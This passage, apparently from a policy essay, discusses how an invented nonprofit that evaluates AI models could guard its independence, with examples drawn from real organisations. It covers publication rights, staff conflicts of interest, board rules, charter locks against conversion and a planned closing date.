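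Several organisations have adopted some of these safeguards. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people cause biological harm, doesn't let developers redact results to hide unfavourable findings. Where disclosure is safe, it publishes its own report alongside the company's so that nobody takes its results out of context. FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It signs confidentiality agreements that often stop it commenting on unreleased models, but promises never to sign one that would limit what it can say about public models. After FrontierMath, Epoch AI committed in *What is Epoch* to keeping ownership of future benchmarks and offering AI companies equal access to them.

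Nonprofits vary more in what they disclose about company money. FAR.AI promises to publish what share of its revenue comes from consulting work with for-profit developers. Epoch lists its company clients, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026, but not what they paid, so readers can't tell how much Epoch depends on them.

For the invented nonprofit, refusing every restrictive contract would cost at most $3 million a year under a 10 per cent cap. Losing access could do much more harm. A law can make a company sign a new contract when the old one ends, which no contract can do. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with it. The developer still chooses the auditor, so the law protects auditors as a group better than it protects any one evaluator that developers don't want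 to hire.

### Shares, jobs and board seats

The nonprofit also needs rules for its own people. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, barred staff from trading in companies on a restricted list and warned that failing to disclose a conflict could count against them at work. A trading ban alone wouldn't require anyone to sell, so staff would keep whatever shares they held when they joined.

Requiring staff to sell their shares is clearer to outsiders but can be costly for recruits. Someone in California who sold $5 million of Anthropic shares could owe more than $1.5 million in tax if nearly all of that value was gain. Federal officials can postpone their federal tax when ethics rules force them to sell, but nonprofit staff can't. Recusal, which Apollo Research uses, is cheaper. If five of the nonprofit's 50 people owned shares in one lab, the other 45 could assess that lab. Recusal wouldn't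 work if the five included everyone senior enough to lead the assessments.

Selling shares doesn't always remove a conflict of interest. When Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for a think tank, a reader asked whether he was doing anything to reduce his financial interest in Anthropic. He replied in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his wife, Anthropic's president, didn't plan to sell all her shares, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights. He also thought a sale would make little difference, because he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company his wife helped run. A nonprofit should therefore ask people about their family and friends as well as their shares, and keep some people off some work regardless of what they own.

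Cooling-off periods, which make evaluators wait before joining a company they have assessed, are harder to adopt. Charnock and colleagues note that nuclear regulation, bank supervision and auditing all use them, but warn that they restrict careers and could make recruitment harder. A nonprofit in California generally can't impose one by contract. A lab could promise not to hire people who have evaluated it for a year, but such agreements between employers can break competition law. As a cheaper substitute, Charnock and colleagues suggest that other staff, who don't work inside the company, periodically review the evaluators' findings. Two people spending a quarter of their time on this would cost the invented nonprofit about $200,000 a year.

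A nonprofit can bar funders from choosing its directors at almost no cost, though it may occasionally lose a donor who insists on a board seat. This rule achieves little by itself. If one foundation supplies 80 per cent of the income, directors will take its views into account whether or not it appointed them.

### Locks against conversion

The nonprofit's founders may also want to stop their successors from turning it into a company. A charter clause could forbid any transfer of its research, software or name to a business in which its staff or directors have a stake. But the board of an American nonprofit can usually amend the charter, so the clause does little to stop directors who want to convert. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 54 OpenAI updates restructure plan* describes a December 2024 plan that included selling controlling shares. A ban on such sales would have stopped OpenAI only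 if its board couldn't first delete the ban. Requiring two votes a year apart to amend the clause would give staff, donors and reporters time to object.

A stronger safeguard would require an outside body, such as a university or another charity, to approve any amendment, merger or sale. That body would have to withstand a lot of pressure. *The OpenAI governance transition* recounts that SoftBank made part of a $40 billion investment in OpenAI conditional on a restructuring. The two attorneys general who won concessions had state law behind them, whereas a private body would have only its contract. The safeguard would be easy to get around if the body shared directors or donors with the nonprofit, or if the founders never appointed it, which is the risk at Luthien. The body would also need its own money for lawyers and the right to choose its successor.

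The founders can also give another charity the right to sue. A grant agreement could name that charity to receive the nonprofit's remaining assets if the nonprofit converted. This would give the charity a financial reason to monitor the nonprofit, and normally the legal standing that ordinary donors lack. The agreement should require written notice of any change and start the time limit for suing only when notice is given, because Elon Musk lost his case against OpenAI by suing too late. The nonprofit could still remove this safeguard by paying the charity to waive its rights. Giving everyone the right to sue would be worse, because rivals and companies the nonprofit criticises could use it to burden the nonprofit with lawsuits.

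None of these safeguards can stop researchers from resigning and starting a company, as three did when they founded Mechanize. A stricter charter may make leaving more attractive.

Charter locks can also do harm when they work. In the nineteenth century Bryan Mullanphy, a former mayor of St Louis, left part of his fortune to help poor travellers on their way to settle in the West. The settlers eventually stopped coming, and a court had to broaden the purpose. AI changes much faster than westward migration did. A charter written in 2023 might have restricted a nonprofit to testing models before release, which would have kept it from studying how companies use them internally. The safest locks restrict who may control or profit from the nonprofit's assets, but don't restrict its methods. A rule that allowed any change after a year's public notice would also let a future board correct a mistake.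 The delay would do little harm to a research group, though it could ruin one that needed investors quickly to build a product.

### A planned closing date

The nonprofit could avoid much of this by planning to spend all its money and close after ten years. If it kept the money in safe bonds earning 4 per cent, it would need about $343 million, even with its pay bill rising 10 per cent a year. That is less than half the $750 million endowment, and the nonprofit would not depend on donors or share prices during those ten years.

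A closing date suits a donor who expects the decisive years to come soon. Someone who shares Paul Christiano's fears about the next three years has little reason to pay for research in 2070. An annual payout of 4 per cent would leave nearly all of a $750 million gift unspent during those three years.

Some organisations in other fields have been planned to close. Atlantic Philanthropies, the foundation of the duty-free entrepreneur Chuck Feeney, gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020, as it had long planned. Convergent Research, an American nonprofit, sets up research organisations meant to last only a few years. The closest case in AI safety is the nonprofit that Apollo Research left behind, which may spend its remaining money on research into scheming. Apollo has not announced a closing date for it.

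The main danger comes in the last two or three years, when all the staff need new jobs and frontier labs are the obvious employers. A bonus for staying until the end would let them finish their final report before looking for work. Paying everyone a bonus of one year's salary would cost about $47 million at the end of the decade, which would add $32 million, or 9 per cent, to the money needed at the start. The nonprofit would also have to transfer its tests, records and experienced staff to a university or government institute before it closed, or the next evaluator would have to start again.

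The closing date could be wrong. If powerful AI arrived later than the donor expected, the nonprofit might close just when people needed it most. Its charter could allow an extension, but if extensions were easy to get, the nonprofit would regain the motive to survive that the closing date was supposed to remove. An outside body could decide whether to extend, based on the evidence about AI risk at the time, and nobody whose salary depended on the decision should have a vote.
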